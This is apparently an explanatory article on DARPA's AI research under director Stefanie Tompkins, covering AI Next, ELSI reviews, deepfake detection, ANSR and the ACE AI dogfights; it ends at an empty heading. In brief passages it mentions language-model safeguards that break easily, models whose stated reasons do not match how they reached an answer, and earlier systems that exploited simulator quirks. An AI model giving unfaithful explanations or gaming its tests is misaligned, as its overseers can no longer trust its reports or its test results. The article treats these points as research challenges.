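# Stefanie Tompkins on DARPA's AI Programs and Trustworthy Military AI

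## Who is Stefanie Tompkins, and what did she tell Congress about DARPA's AI research?

Stefanie Tompkins is an American geologist and former Army intelligence officer who directed the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) from March 2021 until early 2025. DARPA funds high-risk research for the US military and has no laboratories of its own. It has worked on artificial intelligence since the 1960s, and AI made up about a tenth of its budget request for fiscal 2023. Tompkins described that work to two Senate subcommittees, first in April 2021, four weeks after she became director, and again in April 2022.

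Tompkins studied geology and geophysics at Princeton and served in the Army from 1987 to 1991, leading a platoon in South Korea, according to *Rapid Research*, Brook's (2021) profile in Brown University's alumni magazine. At Brown she earned a doctorate in geology with a dissertation on the composition of the lunar crust. She then spent ten years at Science Applications International Corporation, a government contractor, where her projects included planetary mapping and imaging spectroscopy, according to her DARPA biography, *Dr. Stefanie Tompkins*. When DARPA (2021) announced her appointment, it noted that she had previously worked there from 2007 through 2017. She started as a program manager, with projects that included navigation without GPS, and rose to chief of staff and then director of the Defense Sciences Office, the most exploratory part of the agency.

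After that decade, Tompkins spent three years at the Colorado School of Mines, an engineering university, before returning to DARPA as its 23rd director. She went back to Mines in May 2025 as provost, its chief academic officer, and Colorado School of Mines' *Leadership Team* page still lists her in the post. Her successor at DARPA, Stephen Winchell, took office the same month, and DARPA (2025) introduced him as an expert in AI and autonomy. Tompkins was not an expert in those fields, and she testified about AI as the manager of a research portfolio that other people designed.

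### How DARPA works

Those other people are the program managers, DARPA employees on short appointments who each design a research program and choose the outside teams to carry it out. In AFCEA's *On Point*, an interview for an association of military communications professionals, Tompkins called protecting this arrangement her highest priority and described it as hiring managers "for short tenures and letting them loose." She told senators in 2021 that all of the agency's research money goes to outside partners, according to the hearing record, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2022* (2021).

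A year later, she described DARPA's size in answers printed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense's Posture for Support* (2022). DARPA had just under 200 government employees. It started about 50 programs a year, ended about as many, and had roughly 250 running, which implies that an average program lasts about five years.

DARPA's work is aimed at strategic surprise, an unexpected technological advance that shifts military advantage. Tompkins told the appropriators in 2021 that the agency exists to prevent such surprises, and told the Armed Services subcommittee in 2022 that it exists to create them. In her account, DARPA prevents surprises by making the advances first. Her favorite example was the mRNA vaccine. DARPA began investing in vaccines made from genetic code in 2011, when few people outside the field had heard of them,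 and companies it had backed later released Covid-19 vaccines.

Tompkins told senators in her 2022 statement that some of the programs it described would fail, adding, "If they do not, it means we are not trying hard enough." When Senator Mark Kelly, the chairman, asked how many technologies never reach the soldier, she answered from memory that about 23 percent of DARPA's programs "simply did not go anywhere," usually because the idea had not worked.

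That failure rate sounds low for an agency that advertises risk, partly because the other 77 percent includes any project still in progress, such as a technology in the last stages of development at another government laboratory. Tompkins said she did not know what share had reached troops. Michael Brown, who ran the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, told the same hearing that 45 percent of its projects made the transition. He counted only projects with a working prototype, a production contract and a budget, so the two figures cannot be used to rank the offices.

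### Three waves of AI

Tompkins gave her fullest account of DARPA's AI portfolio in her written statement of 6 April 2022, *Accelerating Innovation for the Warfighter* (Tompkins, 2022). She divided the history of AI into three waves, a scheme DARPA already used. The first was "rule-based," the second "statistical-learning-based," and the third, still to come, "contextual adaptation."

She named the waves without illustrating them, but one task, finding tanks in photographs, is enough to show the difference:

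- **Hand-written rules.** Engineers write down what a tank looks like: tracks, a turret, a long barrel. The program checks each photograph against the list. It can show exactly why it reached its answer, and it misses any tank whose barrel is hidden behind a tree.
- **Statistical learning.** Engineers write no description. They give the program many thousands of photographs that people have labeled "tank" or "no tank," and it adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. It copes with the tree, but it may go wrong on snow if its training photographs all came from a desert.
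- **Contextual adaptation.** The program meets its first snowfield and adjusts. It takes into account that snow hides outlines and that heavy vehicles leave ruts, and it can give those reasons to the analyst who has to act on the answer.

DARPA pursued the third wave through AI Next, a campaign it announced in September 2018 with more than $2 billion over several years for both existing and new programs. Tompkins reported that by April 2022, more than 39 programs were trying to advance AI itself, up from more than 30 in her testimony a year earlier. More than 60 others were applying AI to other problems, such as sharing radio spectrum or patching software. The research aims included making AI systems more robust and secure, reducing the data and electric power they need, and giving them common sense and the ability to explain their answers.

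Alongside its large programs, DARPA ran a scheme of small, fast grants called Artificial Intelligence Exploration. A team with a risky idea could receive up to $1 million within 90 days and had 18 months to find out whether the idea was feasible. DARPA had made 141 of these awards by April 2021 and 244 by April 2022, across more than 37 topics, for at most $244 million in total. By then, at least two topics had led to significant further investment. That seems low, though many of the awards were less than a year old.

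In 2021 Tompkins chose a program called Assured Autonomy as her representative example of AI Next. It addressed the risk that a vehicle steered by a learned component might behave well in every test but badly in a situation the tests left out. Researchers surrounded the learned component with separate checks, some based on mathematical models of safe behavior, and tested the system on a small aircraft as it taxied. When an obstacle appeared, the checks triggered a route around it. When the researchers obscured the camera or added noise to its image, the checks detected that the image was unreliable and stopped the aircraft until it could continue safely. Tompkins called these results "early signs of progress," which is fair because there was no published count of how often the checks missed a problem.

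### The budget, and the end of AI Next

DARPA asked Congress for $4.1 billion for fiscal 2023, including $412 million for AI, according to *DARPA budget request seeks to bolster 'critical' defense technologies*, a report by the defense technology news outlet C4ISRNET. The request included almost the same amount for biotechnology and more than twice as much, $883 million, for microelectronics.

Most of the AI money was still in AI Next, but Tompkins was already winding the campaign down. She called it a success and pointed out that almost half of the agency's 250 programs were already developing AI or finding new uses for it. With AI so common across the agency, she saw no further need for a "major top-down push," C4ISRNET reported. DARPA had launched AI Next to reach a third wave of AI, but Tompkins ended it because AI had spread through the agency's programs, which could have happened with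 second-wave methods alone. In 2023 the agency followed it with AI Forward, an initiative to find research directions for trustworthy AI.

Senators did not press Tompkins on any of this. At the 2021 hearing, Senator Richard Shelby raised Chinese and Russian progress in quantum technology and AI, but Barbara McQuiston, then the acting head of Pentagon research, answered him by talking about quantum. In 2022, Kelly named AI among the technologies he wanted to hear about, and later asked how the Pentagon could recruit people to build it. That question went to Heidi Shyu, the under secretary for research, who mentioned elsewhere in the hearing that the Defense Department had more than 700 AI programs. No senator at the 2022 hearing asked Tompkins specifically about AI, so the AI claims in her written statement went into the record unexamined. Two of those claims include numbers that deserve a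 closer look.

### Learning with Less Labeling

Companies train image-recognition systems on huge collections of hand-labeled pictures. Tompkins said DARPA had tried these models on military and intelligence problems, where "they fail." She gave three reasons: the subjects of military images and recordings are not cooperating, some of the material is seized and damaged, and military sensors differ from commercial ones, so their output looks unlike anything in the commercial training data.

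The Learning with Less Labeling program looked for a way to avoid labeling millions of military images. When a model is trained, the computer searches for the internal settings that produce the fewest errors on the labeled examples. DARPA's researchers tried to generalize the objective of that search so that far fewer labels would be needed. They aimed to train a system from scratch with a million times fewer labeled images than standard practice, and to adapt an existing system to a new job with about 100 labeled examples instead of millions.

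By April 2022 they had a technique that used one-thousandth of the labeled data with a 10 percent loss of accuracy. For a collection of a million labeled images, the cuts are as follows.

| Stage | Reduction | Labeled images left |
|---|---|---|
| Standard practice | none | 1,000,000 |
| Result by April 2022 | 1,000-fold | 1,000 |
| Final goal | 1,000,000-fold | 1 |

The result is useful because one person can label a thousand images in a few days but could not label a million. However, a 10 percent loss of accuracy can mean many more errors. Suppose the original system is right 90 times in 100. The loss reduces that to 81 if Tompkins meant 10 percent of the original accuracy, or to 80 if she meant percentage points. She did not specify which, but either way the errors roughly double, from 10 in 100 to about 20. Whether an analyst can accept that depends on the job.

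The final goal is also a different kind of problem from the result. A thousand labeled images can show a system what tanks look like from several angles and in several kinds of weather, but a single image can't. If the system has to tell tanks from trucks, one label doesn't cover both. With only one label, the system must already have learned to separate tanks from trucks without anyone's labels, and the label only supplies a name. Nearly all of the learning has to come from unlabeled data or earlier training on something else.

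### SIGMA+

Her other example, of applied AI, was SIGMA+, a program to warn authorities of a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive attack on an American city or a military base. In a three-month pilot with the Indianapolis police in 2021, researchers put chemical and biological sensors in several police vehicles to record what the air over a large part of the region normally contains. Then they released simulants, harmless stand-ins for chemical weapons, and used AI-supported software to pick them out from that background.

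Tompkins wrote that the pilot cut nuisance alarms by 75 percent. False alarms are the central difficulty for a system of this kind. Chemical attacks are so rare that nearly every alarm in an ordinary year will be false. If officers have to answer forty false alarms a month, they will soon stop answering, and a 75 percent cut would reduce that number to ten.

The three-quarters drop in false alarms does not by itself show that the detector got better, because making a sensor less sensitive also reduces false alarms while causing it to miss real releases. Tompkins did not give the share of simulant releases the software caught before and after the change, which would show whether that happened. She also reported detection tests only for chemical simulants, one of the five kinds of threat the program covers. She presented the pilot as a first demonstration of the full equipment in a police car,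 with trials in other cities to follow, and it is persuasive enough for that purpose.

### Do commercial models fail on military data?

Tompkins made this claim in April 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, and large pretrained models like the one behind it have since become the standard way to build AI. Developers train such a model once on a huge collection of text, and often images, most of it not labeled for any particular task. Users can then apply it to a new task by giving it written instructions or a few examples.

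This removes a good part of her argument. She had described commercial AI as a product of huge labeled datasets, and on that view a military without them was bound to fall behind. Pretraining removes much of the need for such datasets. It also comes very close to the final goal of Learning with Less Labeling, which required a system that does nearly all of its learning before it receives a label. Commercial developers took the approach DARPA was pursuing, with more data and more computing power.

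Her point about sensors is harder to dismiss. A model learns from its training data, and public photographs include few radar returns or frames from a damaged phone. More pretraining on ordinary pictures helps with such material only to the extent that the patterns carry over. The Indianapolis pilot is modest evidence for her view, because the researchers needed a record of the local air before their software could tell a simulant from the city's usual chemistry. But she said "they fail" about all commercial models without citing a specific model, task or error rate. The claim may have been accurate for the systems DARPA had tried by 2022, but only a test on the same images can show how a current model would do. At the same hearing, Brown argued that 11 of the Pentagon's 14 critical technologies were commercial and that the military should adopt them much faster, advice that has held up better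 for AI than her claim.

DARPA's division of AI into three waves has also held up only in part. In 2021 Tompkins told the Senate Appropriations Committee that DARPA was pushing "beyond second-wave machine learning techniques" toward contextual reasoning. Large pretrained models belong to the second wave, since they learn statistically from data on a very large scale. Yet they adjust to context within a single conversation, answer common-sense questions and give reasons for their answers, all abilities that DARPA had assigned to the third wave. The scheme was wrong as a forecast that machines would need a technique other than machine learning to do these things.

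It holds up better as a list of what a military user needs. A model can produce a fluent reason for its answer that has little to do with how it reached that answer, so we do not yet have explanation in DARPA's sense. A capable model also doesn't come with evidence that it will behave safely when its camera ices over. The Assured Autonomy researchers got that evidence for their taxiing aircraft from checks outside the learned component, some of them built on formal models of safe behavior. A larger network in the cockpit would still need similar checks.

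## What dangers of AI did she speak about, and what did she propose?

Tompkins rarely made predictions about AI. In July 2024 she spoke at NATO to the Future, a small conference hosted by the startup investor Capital Factory. She considered the unintended consequences of generative AI still too uncertain to speculate on, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA moves to mitigate possible unintended consequences of AI* (2024). She proposed that DARPA study the ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI) of its technologies while developing them, so that policymakers have information on which to base decisions.

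Her evidence was ARPANET, the DARPA computer network that grew into the internet. It carried its first signal in October 1969, between two research sites in California. Its original goals included secure communication and information-sharing between research facilities, according to DARPA's *ARPANET* (2020). Tompkins said that people at the time foresaw a remarkable amount, including online computer games, but "never imagined social media."

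She had already used the internet as an example in 2021, when she told Brook that no technology is inherently evil and that everything depends on how people use it. Her other example was mustard gas, a chemical weapon that ended up saving lives because it led to chemotherapy. Together they make a better case than ARPANET alone, a research tool that ended up doing harm, because they show that you can't predict much about an invention's effects from its purpose.

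She named some dangers when interviewers asked. In 2023, when KPMG's Board Leadership Center, a service for company directors, asked her about ChatGPT, she said that large language models could bring both technological and societal surprise, and that unreleased versions appeared significantly better than anything public. She was concerned about bias but saw progress on it.

Tompkins gave her plainest warning in the AFCEA interview, after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. She said the greatest threats arise where there is the greatest uncertainty. Her example was the misuse of AI, by states but also through its effects on society and the economy, which "could be quite damaging." She immediately added that AI promised immense benefits.

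AI was not her main concern in that interview. When AFCEA asked which three capabilities she would give troops, she chose independence from supply chains, protection from cyberattack and better medical protection. In the published versions of these interviews and the July talk, she does not discuss AI systems that act against their operators' wishes or AI that helps people make biological weapons. The published questions did not cover either risk, so her silence does not show what she thinks about them.

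### What an ELSI study can find out

The term ELSI comes from the Human Genome Project, and Tompkins applied it well beyond AI. In a May 2022 talk on neurotechnology, she said that researchers must consider the implications of every new technology, including non-lethal ones, according to NSI's *DARPA Director Stefanie Tompkins Kick-off for the New SMA Series* (2022). By July 2024 she was putting more emphasis on how this work could help policymakers. She argued that researchers should ask how a program's success would affect the world around it and what information officials would then need. Without that information, she argued, officials fall back on "really extreme answers," either simply enjoying the technology or banning it.

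An ELSI study in 1969 would not have foreseen social media if nobody at the time could. Rebecca Crootof, a University of Richmond law professor who became DARPA's first ELSI visiting scholar in 2024, gave the best reply to this problem that July in Frazier, Crootof and Patja's *Rebecca Crootof on AI, DARPA, and the ELSI Framework* (2024), an episode of the Lawfare podcast. She said that some effects of a technology stay unknown because nobody measures them, and that people who build measurements into a program from the beginning have a much better sense of what they have created by the end.

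On this view, an ELSI study provides evidence about what a system does, without requiring forecasts. By counting what people sent, ARPANET's engineers could have found within a few years that researchers were using a network meant for sharing computers largely to write to one another. An official who knew that would have known that any rules for the network had to cover conversation as well as computing, even without predicting Facebook.

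A DARPA program called Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions (FACT) could produce this sort of evidence for AI. It addresses automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a computer's answer. Its researchers are looking for ways to interrupt chatbot conversations that make users think, but don't annoy them so much that they go back to a chatbot without interruptions. Crootof called these "useful speed bumps". The researchers had no answer yet when she spoke.

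Suppose its tests showed that users accept 40 of every 100 wrong answers from an ordinary chatbot, but only 15 when the software first asks for their own view. A commander could then allow the ordinary version for routine paperwork and require the other for intelligence assessments. Tompkins wanted officials to have this middle course, and they would need both numbers to choose it sensibly.

However, a five-year program can test its prototypes on relatively few people. The harms of social media appeared after billions of people had joined and companies had learned to sell their attention. The effects on society and the economy that worried Tompkins would also come from mass adoption, so a program's own tests will mostly miss them. ELSI studies are worth doing for the effects they can measure, but they don't solve the problem she illustrated with ARPANET.

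### How DARPA carried it out

DARPA had used outside ethical and legal advisers on individual programs before it hired Crootof. It described three such programs in *Taking a deeper dive into ELSI implications of new technologies and capabilities* (DARPA, 2024). Safe Genes developed ways to control and reverse genome editing. Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy worked on telling hostile people from harmless ones in cities. The third, In the Moment, studies how to match an algorithm's decisions to those of trusted humans.

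Crootof's task was to make such advice routine. DARPA piloted her one-year post in 2024 and advertised for a successor in *Visiting Scholar*, its job notice for 2025. Under the process she set up, the team planning a new program meets her or an outside expert before DARPA approves the program. They first discuss problems that will come up during the research. For example, a team making a medical wearable should plan early for the approval it will need from the Food and Drug Administration.

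Then they assume that the program meets every technical goal and ask who would use the result, who could be harmed or feel threatened by it, and how an enemy might use it against the United States. The adviser's recommendations can change the program. Crootof suggested that if a technology would do the most good when widely used, the program could make a low price one of its measures of success.

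DARPA starts about 50 new programs a year, so this comes to roughly one review a week for a single scholar and the experts she recruits. If staff came to think that ELSI meant having one conversation and filling in a worksheet, Crootof said, "that would be a failure." She wanted everyone on a program to keep asking ELSI questions until the program ended.

Tompkins claimed that this work also saves time. During a September 2023 visit to the University of South Florida for a summit on the ethics of autonomous warfare, she said ELSI "enables faster progress to a better solution," according to the Global and National Security Institute's *Dr. Stefanie Tompkins, Director of DARPA, Speaks at USF*.

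Crootof had seen some evidence for this as an outside adviser to an earlier DARPA program, which she did not name. DARPA had planned to compare one track of the program that followed the advisers' recommendations with another that did not. The engineers thought every recommendation was good engineering and wanted to adopt them all, so DARPA dropped the comparison. The program stayed on schedule, and the team that adopted the most recommendations was the only one to meet all its technical targets.

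The story is encouraging but a weak test of Tompkins's claim. Once DARPA had dropped the comparison, nobody could tell whether the advice had improved the team or the best team had been the most willing to take advice. The engineers' reaction is more convincing, since they had no obvious reason to praise suggestions that got in their way.

### Can DARPA judge its own work?

During the Florida visit, someone asked Tompkins whether autonomous warfare is a good thing, and where the human should end and the machine begin. She said DARPA was exploring the implications of autonomous systems, which helped it inform the leaders "who have to decide how technology should be used," but she did not give an opinion.

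Crootof similarly argued that nobody at DARPA is, or should be, legally liable for choices about which military technologies to develop, but she thought the agency has a moral responsibility to reduce harm and accidents. DARPA does not control how the armed forces use its inventions, but it can design those inventions to record how their users make decisions, which would help investigators after an accident.

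Kevin Frazier, the law professor who hosted the podcast, was sympathetic but had doubts. He suggested that an ordinary person would not believe that the military ever slows down to consider the worst case. He also asked whether ethical advice at the research stage comes too early, since the main worry about AI weapons is how people use them in the field. Crootof answered that the questions have to come "early and often." That works while DARPA is running a program, but it can't cover the years after a military service takes over the technology.

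Frazier then asked whether a review ever considers not starting a program at all. He gave the example of a $78 million DARPA program to develop more efficient AI chips, which China or Russia might see as a move in an arms race. Crootof said the agency should weigh the added benefits and risks against what others are already doing, and also consider the consequences of holding back. This test is reasonable but lenient, because almost any AI project looks like a small addition when rivals are working on the same thing. She gave no example of a review that had stopped a program.

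She may have had one, since most of her work concerned undecided programs that she was not allowed to discuss. That secrecy is hard to avoid, but it fits poorly with the advice Tompkins had passed on in her 2022 neurotechnology talk. A committee's recommendations included publicly declaring concerns about a technology's use and engaging constantly with the public. DARPA has made podcasts about ELSI, and Tompkins introduces the subject in DARPA's *Discussing ethical, legal, and societal implication considerations* (2024). A published review that included the recommendations and what the program did about them would give outsiders more to judge.

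### The race with China

On whether the United States is ahead of China in AI, Tompkins said, "The answer is nuanced, it's never as simple as ahead or behind," as Mitchell reported in *DARPA director cites U.S. advantages in AI race with China* (2024). She granted that the Chinese government has "vast data" on its citizens. She saw the American advantage in the separate, dispersed roles of government and the private sector, an arrangement she said also fits American values.

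She had been more confident earlier. GovConWire's *DARPA Director Stefanie Tompkins to Serve as a Keynote Speaker* (2022) quoted her as saying that the country "continues to maintain the lead," though she was talking about technology in general. Her later answer is more useful because a country can lead in one part of AI and trail in another.

Tompkins told senators in 2022 that commercial data prepares a model poorly for military sensors. If she is right, China's advantage in data may be limited, because records of its citizens should help it watch its own population much more than they help it recognize a foreign tank on radar.

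### Manipulated media

DARPA worked directly on one danger of generative AI, which is that people take fake photographs, recordings and videos for real. In March 2024, Matt Turek, deputy director of the office that runs much of the agency's AI research, listed four areas of AI work. One was "confidence in the information domain," which includes tools for detecting manipulated media, according to the US Department of Defense's *DARPA Aims to Develop AI, Autonomy Applications Warfighters* (2024). Turek and Wil Corvey, a program manager, did much of DARPA's public speaking on deepfakes. Tompkins did not mention deepfakes in the KPMG or AFCEA interviews.

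DARPA started the Media Forensics program in 2016 and followed it in 2020 with Semantic Forensics (SemaFor). Much forensic software looks for physical traces in a file. For example, a camera's sensor leaves a faint pattern of noise across a photograph, and pasting in a face from another picture breaks the pattern. Image generators leave statistical patterns of their own. These traces are useful, but resizing or compressing a picture can wipe them out.

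SemaFor added a search for errors of meaning. A generated portrait may have two different earrings, or a photograph's caption may name a city whose buses are a different color from those in the picture. Such errors survive compression, and a forger has to avoid all of them because an analyst needs to find only one. But they become rarer as generators improve, and a wrong caption can also be an honest mistake.

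The program had three tasks: detection, attribution and characterization. Suppose a news story appears online under a famous newspaper's name, with a photograph and a recording of a general's voice. Detection means finding out whether someone generated or altered any part of the story. Attribution means working out where it came from, including whether the newspaper produced it. Characterization means judging its purpose, since a parody and an attempt to start a panic may use the same software. In *Demystifying deepfakes*, a podcast episode with Corvey, DARPA stressed this interest in intent.

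SemaFor ended in September 2024. In *Furthering deepfake defenses* (March 2025), DARPA reported that the program had produced tools for all three tasks, covering images, video, audio and text, and that many were free to download. DARPA was also passing the technology to government agencies and working with companies to sell it. The announcement included no accuracy figures, so the program's success is hard to judge.

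The figures matter because fakes are a small share of what people post. Suppose a platform receives a million videos, of which 1,000 are fake, and its detector is right 95 percent of the time on both real and fake videos. The detector will catch 950 of the fakes, but it will also flag 49,950 real videos. Fewer than 2 in 100 flagged videos will be fake. A tool like that could help an analyst choose what to examine first, but a platform could not safely let it delete videos.

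Turek was more modest about the technology, comparing it to spam filtering and saying that technical solutions "don't solve the entirety of the problem," according to GovCIO Media's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media*. Part of the unsolved problem came up at a Washington Post conference on 21 March 2024, where Tompkins also discussed AI's impact on society, according to the Post's *DARPA Director Stefanie Tompkins and Open AI's Anna Makanju* (2024).

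In a separate session at the conference, recorded by The Washington Post (2024), the reporter Pranshu Verma described the "liar's dividend," the benefit politicians get from being able to dismiss real evidence as fake. His example was Donald Trump, who had claimed that an advertisement showing his real gaffes was AI-generated. A detector helps less here than against a forgery, because a video with no detectable sign of manipulation may be either real or a skilled forgery.

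Propaganda can also work without faked media. A foreign government can run hundreds of false accounts that share real photographs and sincere opinions, and a media detector will not flag the posts. Another DARPA program, Influence Campaign Awareness and Sensemaking (INCAS), developed tools to help analysts spot and track such campaigns across many posts.

SemaFor's tools are also used against fakes from generators that did not exist when the program ended. A detector that has learned the traces of one generator may miss those of the next, so a good score in 2024 would be weak evidence of how well it detects videos made in 2026. DARPA planned for this by handing SemaFor's open competition, AI FORCE, to the Digital Safety Research Institute, a nonprofit group that tests products. The institute agreed to run the challenges, announce the results and award research grants so that detection research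 could continue after the program ended.

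## What did DARPA mean by trustworthy AI, and how did it test for it?

DARPA's Information Innovation Office (I2O), which runs much of the agency's AI research, set out to build AI systems that people can trust with their lives "and not be foolish to do so." DARPA's *How to create AI technology we can trust* (2023) uses these words to introduce a talk by Kathleen Fisher, who directed the office. Her deputy, Matt Turek, used almost the same words in *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), an interview at CSIS, a Washington research institute. The part about foolishness matters most, because people can easily trust a machine they shouldn't.

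Turek said the military could not simply wait for companies to meet this standard. A company looks for a quick business case, so it can start where mistakes do little harm. The armed forces have less choice about where they use AI because an adversary may force the decision, and some of their uses involve life-or-death recommendations. He thought language models could help with summaries and paperwork, but said their safeguards broke down "pretty easily," which would not be acceptable in a weapon.

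In DefenseScoop's *How DARPA's AI Forward program seeks 'new directions'*, Turek compared AI development to building a bridge by trial and error. The builders drive cars and trucks over it, and if it falls down, they rebuild it differently until it stays up. Real bridge engineers know beforehand what load each beam will carry. Models have become far more capable since that 2023 interview, but the comparison still holds because developers learn what a new model can do mainly by testing it after training.

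### AI Forward

DARPA announced AI Forward in February 2023 to find research that would close this gap. Fisher said AI still needed work before it would operate reliably, interact appropriately with people and meet national needs ethically (DARPA, 2023). The agency adopted these three conditions as its description of trustworthy AI. It named three areas of research: foundational theory, to establish what a given system can and cannot do; AI engineering, to make systems work as intended outside the laboratory; and human-AI teaming, to make systems good partners for people with different backgrounds.

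None of the three areas was specifically about ethics, but the researchers DARPA invited raised the subject themselves. About 200 people attended two workshops, one online in June 2023 and one in Boston that summer. In DARPA's *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (2023), Fisher said they produced "probably 800 or so crazy ideas" and narrowed them to 35. The most popular themes were aligning AI with human intentions, describing social norms and values in a form machines can use, and defending against people who use those values as weapons.

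The participants wrote three-page papers on their best ideas, which DARPA used to choose topics for its small, fast Artificial Intelligence Exploration grants. By October 2023, Fisher expected to launch three such topics, one more than planned. One workshop idea, adding friction to conversations with AI, is also the basis of the FACT program. AI Forward was mainly a way to choose research, so programs that were already under way better show how DARPA tested for trustworthiness.

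### Combining learning with logic

DARPA had opened one of them, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), in June 2022. It grew out of a weakness in Assured Autonomy, the program whose safety checks stopped a taxiing aircraft when its camera became unreliable. If the learned component is easily confused, the checks intervene so often that the vehicle stays safe but never finishes its mission. Engineers can retrain the component, but this is not guaranteed to fix the defect, according to DARPA's call for proposals, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022).

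The call defined a trustworthy system as one that keeps working when conditions change or an enemy interferes, comes with evidence about its safety and risks, and behaves predictably when compared with a written specification. DARPA expected ordinary machine learning to fall short on all of this, so it asked researchers to combine learning with symbolic reasoning, which works with explicit rules and equations. It sketched one way of training such a hybrid:

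1. A neural network adjusts its internal numbers to fit the data, as in ordinary machine learning.
2. A second procedure searches for a combination of known rules, equations or short programs that would reproduce the same data.
3. The computer joins the two descriptions and measures how well they fit together.
4. It repeats the process until the symbolic description stops changing.

In use, the system looks for an answer that satisfies both descriptions. Suppose a drone is tracking a truck and its neural network reports that the truck has passed through a building. The symbolic part contains the rule that trucks cannot do this, so the system looks for another explanation, such as a second truck on the far side. An engineer can also read the rules and, in some cases, prove that the drone will obey them.

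An engineer may be able to prove that a drone never flies within five meters of an obstacle it has detected, but this kind of proof doesn't cover a power line the drone fails to detect. Detection still depends on the neural network, so someone has to test it.

DARPA based its confidence on two earlier results, each for a specific application. In one, a hybrid system learned to control a vehicle through short, readable programs and avoided crashes in an unfamiliar environment. In the other, symbolic reasoning corrected a network's estimates of where objects were, raising accuracy 30 to 40 percent above the baseline in several cases. Vanderbilt University had researchers on ANSR, and its *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)* acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated the expected benefits in "convincing, scaled examples."

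ANSR was meant to provide one. DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) describes three phases, starting in game environments and ending with a live exercise in which an autonomous aircraft carries out a reconnaissance mission. The aircraft would also carry an "effects payload," a military term that can cover weapons, and a human supervisor would control its use.

In the call for proposals, DARPA also argued that the industry's trend toward ever larger models was "not sustainable" because of the data and computing power they need. This was a poor forecast, as companies have kept building larger models since 2022 with great success. But the argument for rules that an engineer can check does not depend on that forecast.

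### Matching human judgment in triage

Another I2O program, In the Moment, studied battlefield triage, where a medic with too few supplies has to choose whom to treat and there is no correct answer to check the choice against. According to DARPA's podcast episode *When should machines decide*, the program's researchers asked when a person would delegate such a decision to AI, and whether it matters that the AI shares the values of people they trust.

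In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) tested whether they could give a language model a particular set of values. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 triage scenarios, each about one of six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and a preference for saving the most people. Each possible answer reflected either a high or a low level of the attribute. The researchers then used the model's instructions to describe the level they wanted, and counted how often it chose the matching answer.

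They also added a form of voting. To get a fair decision, they asked the model five times with instructions to be fair and five times with instructions to be unfair. Each choice gained a vote when the fair version picked it and lost one when the unfair version did. A choice with four fair votes and one unfair vote would score three.

The table gives a combined score out of 100, which is high only if the model can follow instructions in both directions.

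| Model | No instructions | Instructions | Instructions and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 41.3 | 42.1 | 42.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.1 | 63.0 | 81.5 |
| Llama2-7B | 45.9 | 56.8 | 73.9 |
| Llama2-13B | 43.8 | 74.7 | 84.3 |

Three of the four models improved greatly without retraining, while Falcon hardly changed. All four were small even by 2024 standards, so a current model would probably do better. However, the scenario writers labeled the answers themselves and meant the labels to be obvious. The experiment shows that a model can follow a clear description of a value, which is easier than predicting what a particular trusted medic would do.

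The best model followed low settings slightly better than high ones, 86.4 percent against 83.0 percent. A low setting for fairness can mean favoring friends or people of high status. The method therefore lets a commander set the model's values, and whether its decisions are ethical depends on the values the commander picks. *ALIGN* (2025) describes later software that lets users select an attribute and compare how differently configured systems decide the same case, which at least makes the choice of values visible.

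### Dogfights with an AI pilot

DARPA's most ambitious experiment on trust was Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which began in 2019. It used dogfighting, close combat between fighter aircraft, to test whether pilots could hand the flying to AI while they managed the wider battle. In August 2020, seven months before Tompkins became director, software from the small company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5-0 in a simulator, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

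The simulator made the software's task easier by giving it perfect information about both aircraft, which no pilot has in combat (Aviation Today, 2020). The software's developers had also not yet trained it to follow safety rules, including limits that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. Colonel Dan Javorsek, the program manager at the time, warned that earlier systems had often failed outside simulators because they relied on quirks of the simulation, according to The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA's Virtual Dogfights* (2021).

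In December 2022, the researchers moved their software to the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. They found some differences from the simulations but no major problems, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The X-62A made 21 test flights by September 2023, when it spent two weeks flying against an F-16 with a human pilot. It began with defensive maneuvers and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

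Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off but never had to during the dogfights, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, and the engineers could sometimes load a new version while the aircraft was in the air. Revising software that quickly is useful, but it also means that the flights tested many versions, some only briefly.

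Even 21 perfect flights by one version would be weak evidence that it rarely fails. A system that failed on 13 percent of its flights would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing 21 without a failure. A pilot who flies hundreds of missions needs a much lower failure rate. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), the team also had no method for proving that the software would follow its safety and combat rules, so it had to train the software to comply and test whether it did.

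Officials declined to say how often the AI had won. The program manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said the purpose was to show that such software could be tested safely in air combat, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). The team achieved that goal, which was sensible for first flights. But Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said in December 2023 that DARPA had briefed him on tests of crewed against uncrewed combat, and that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test." Outsiders cannot tell how much that means for a real fight without the scores or the rules.

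The work continued after Tompkins left. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that AI was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. Brigadier General James Valpiani, a DARPA program manager who had commanded the test pilot school during the X-62A flights, said "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI.

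### Did pilots trust it, and should they have?

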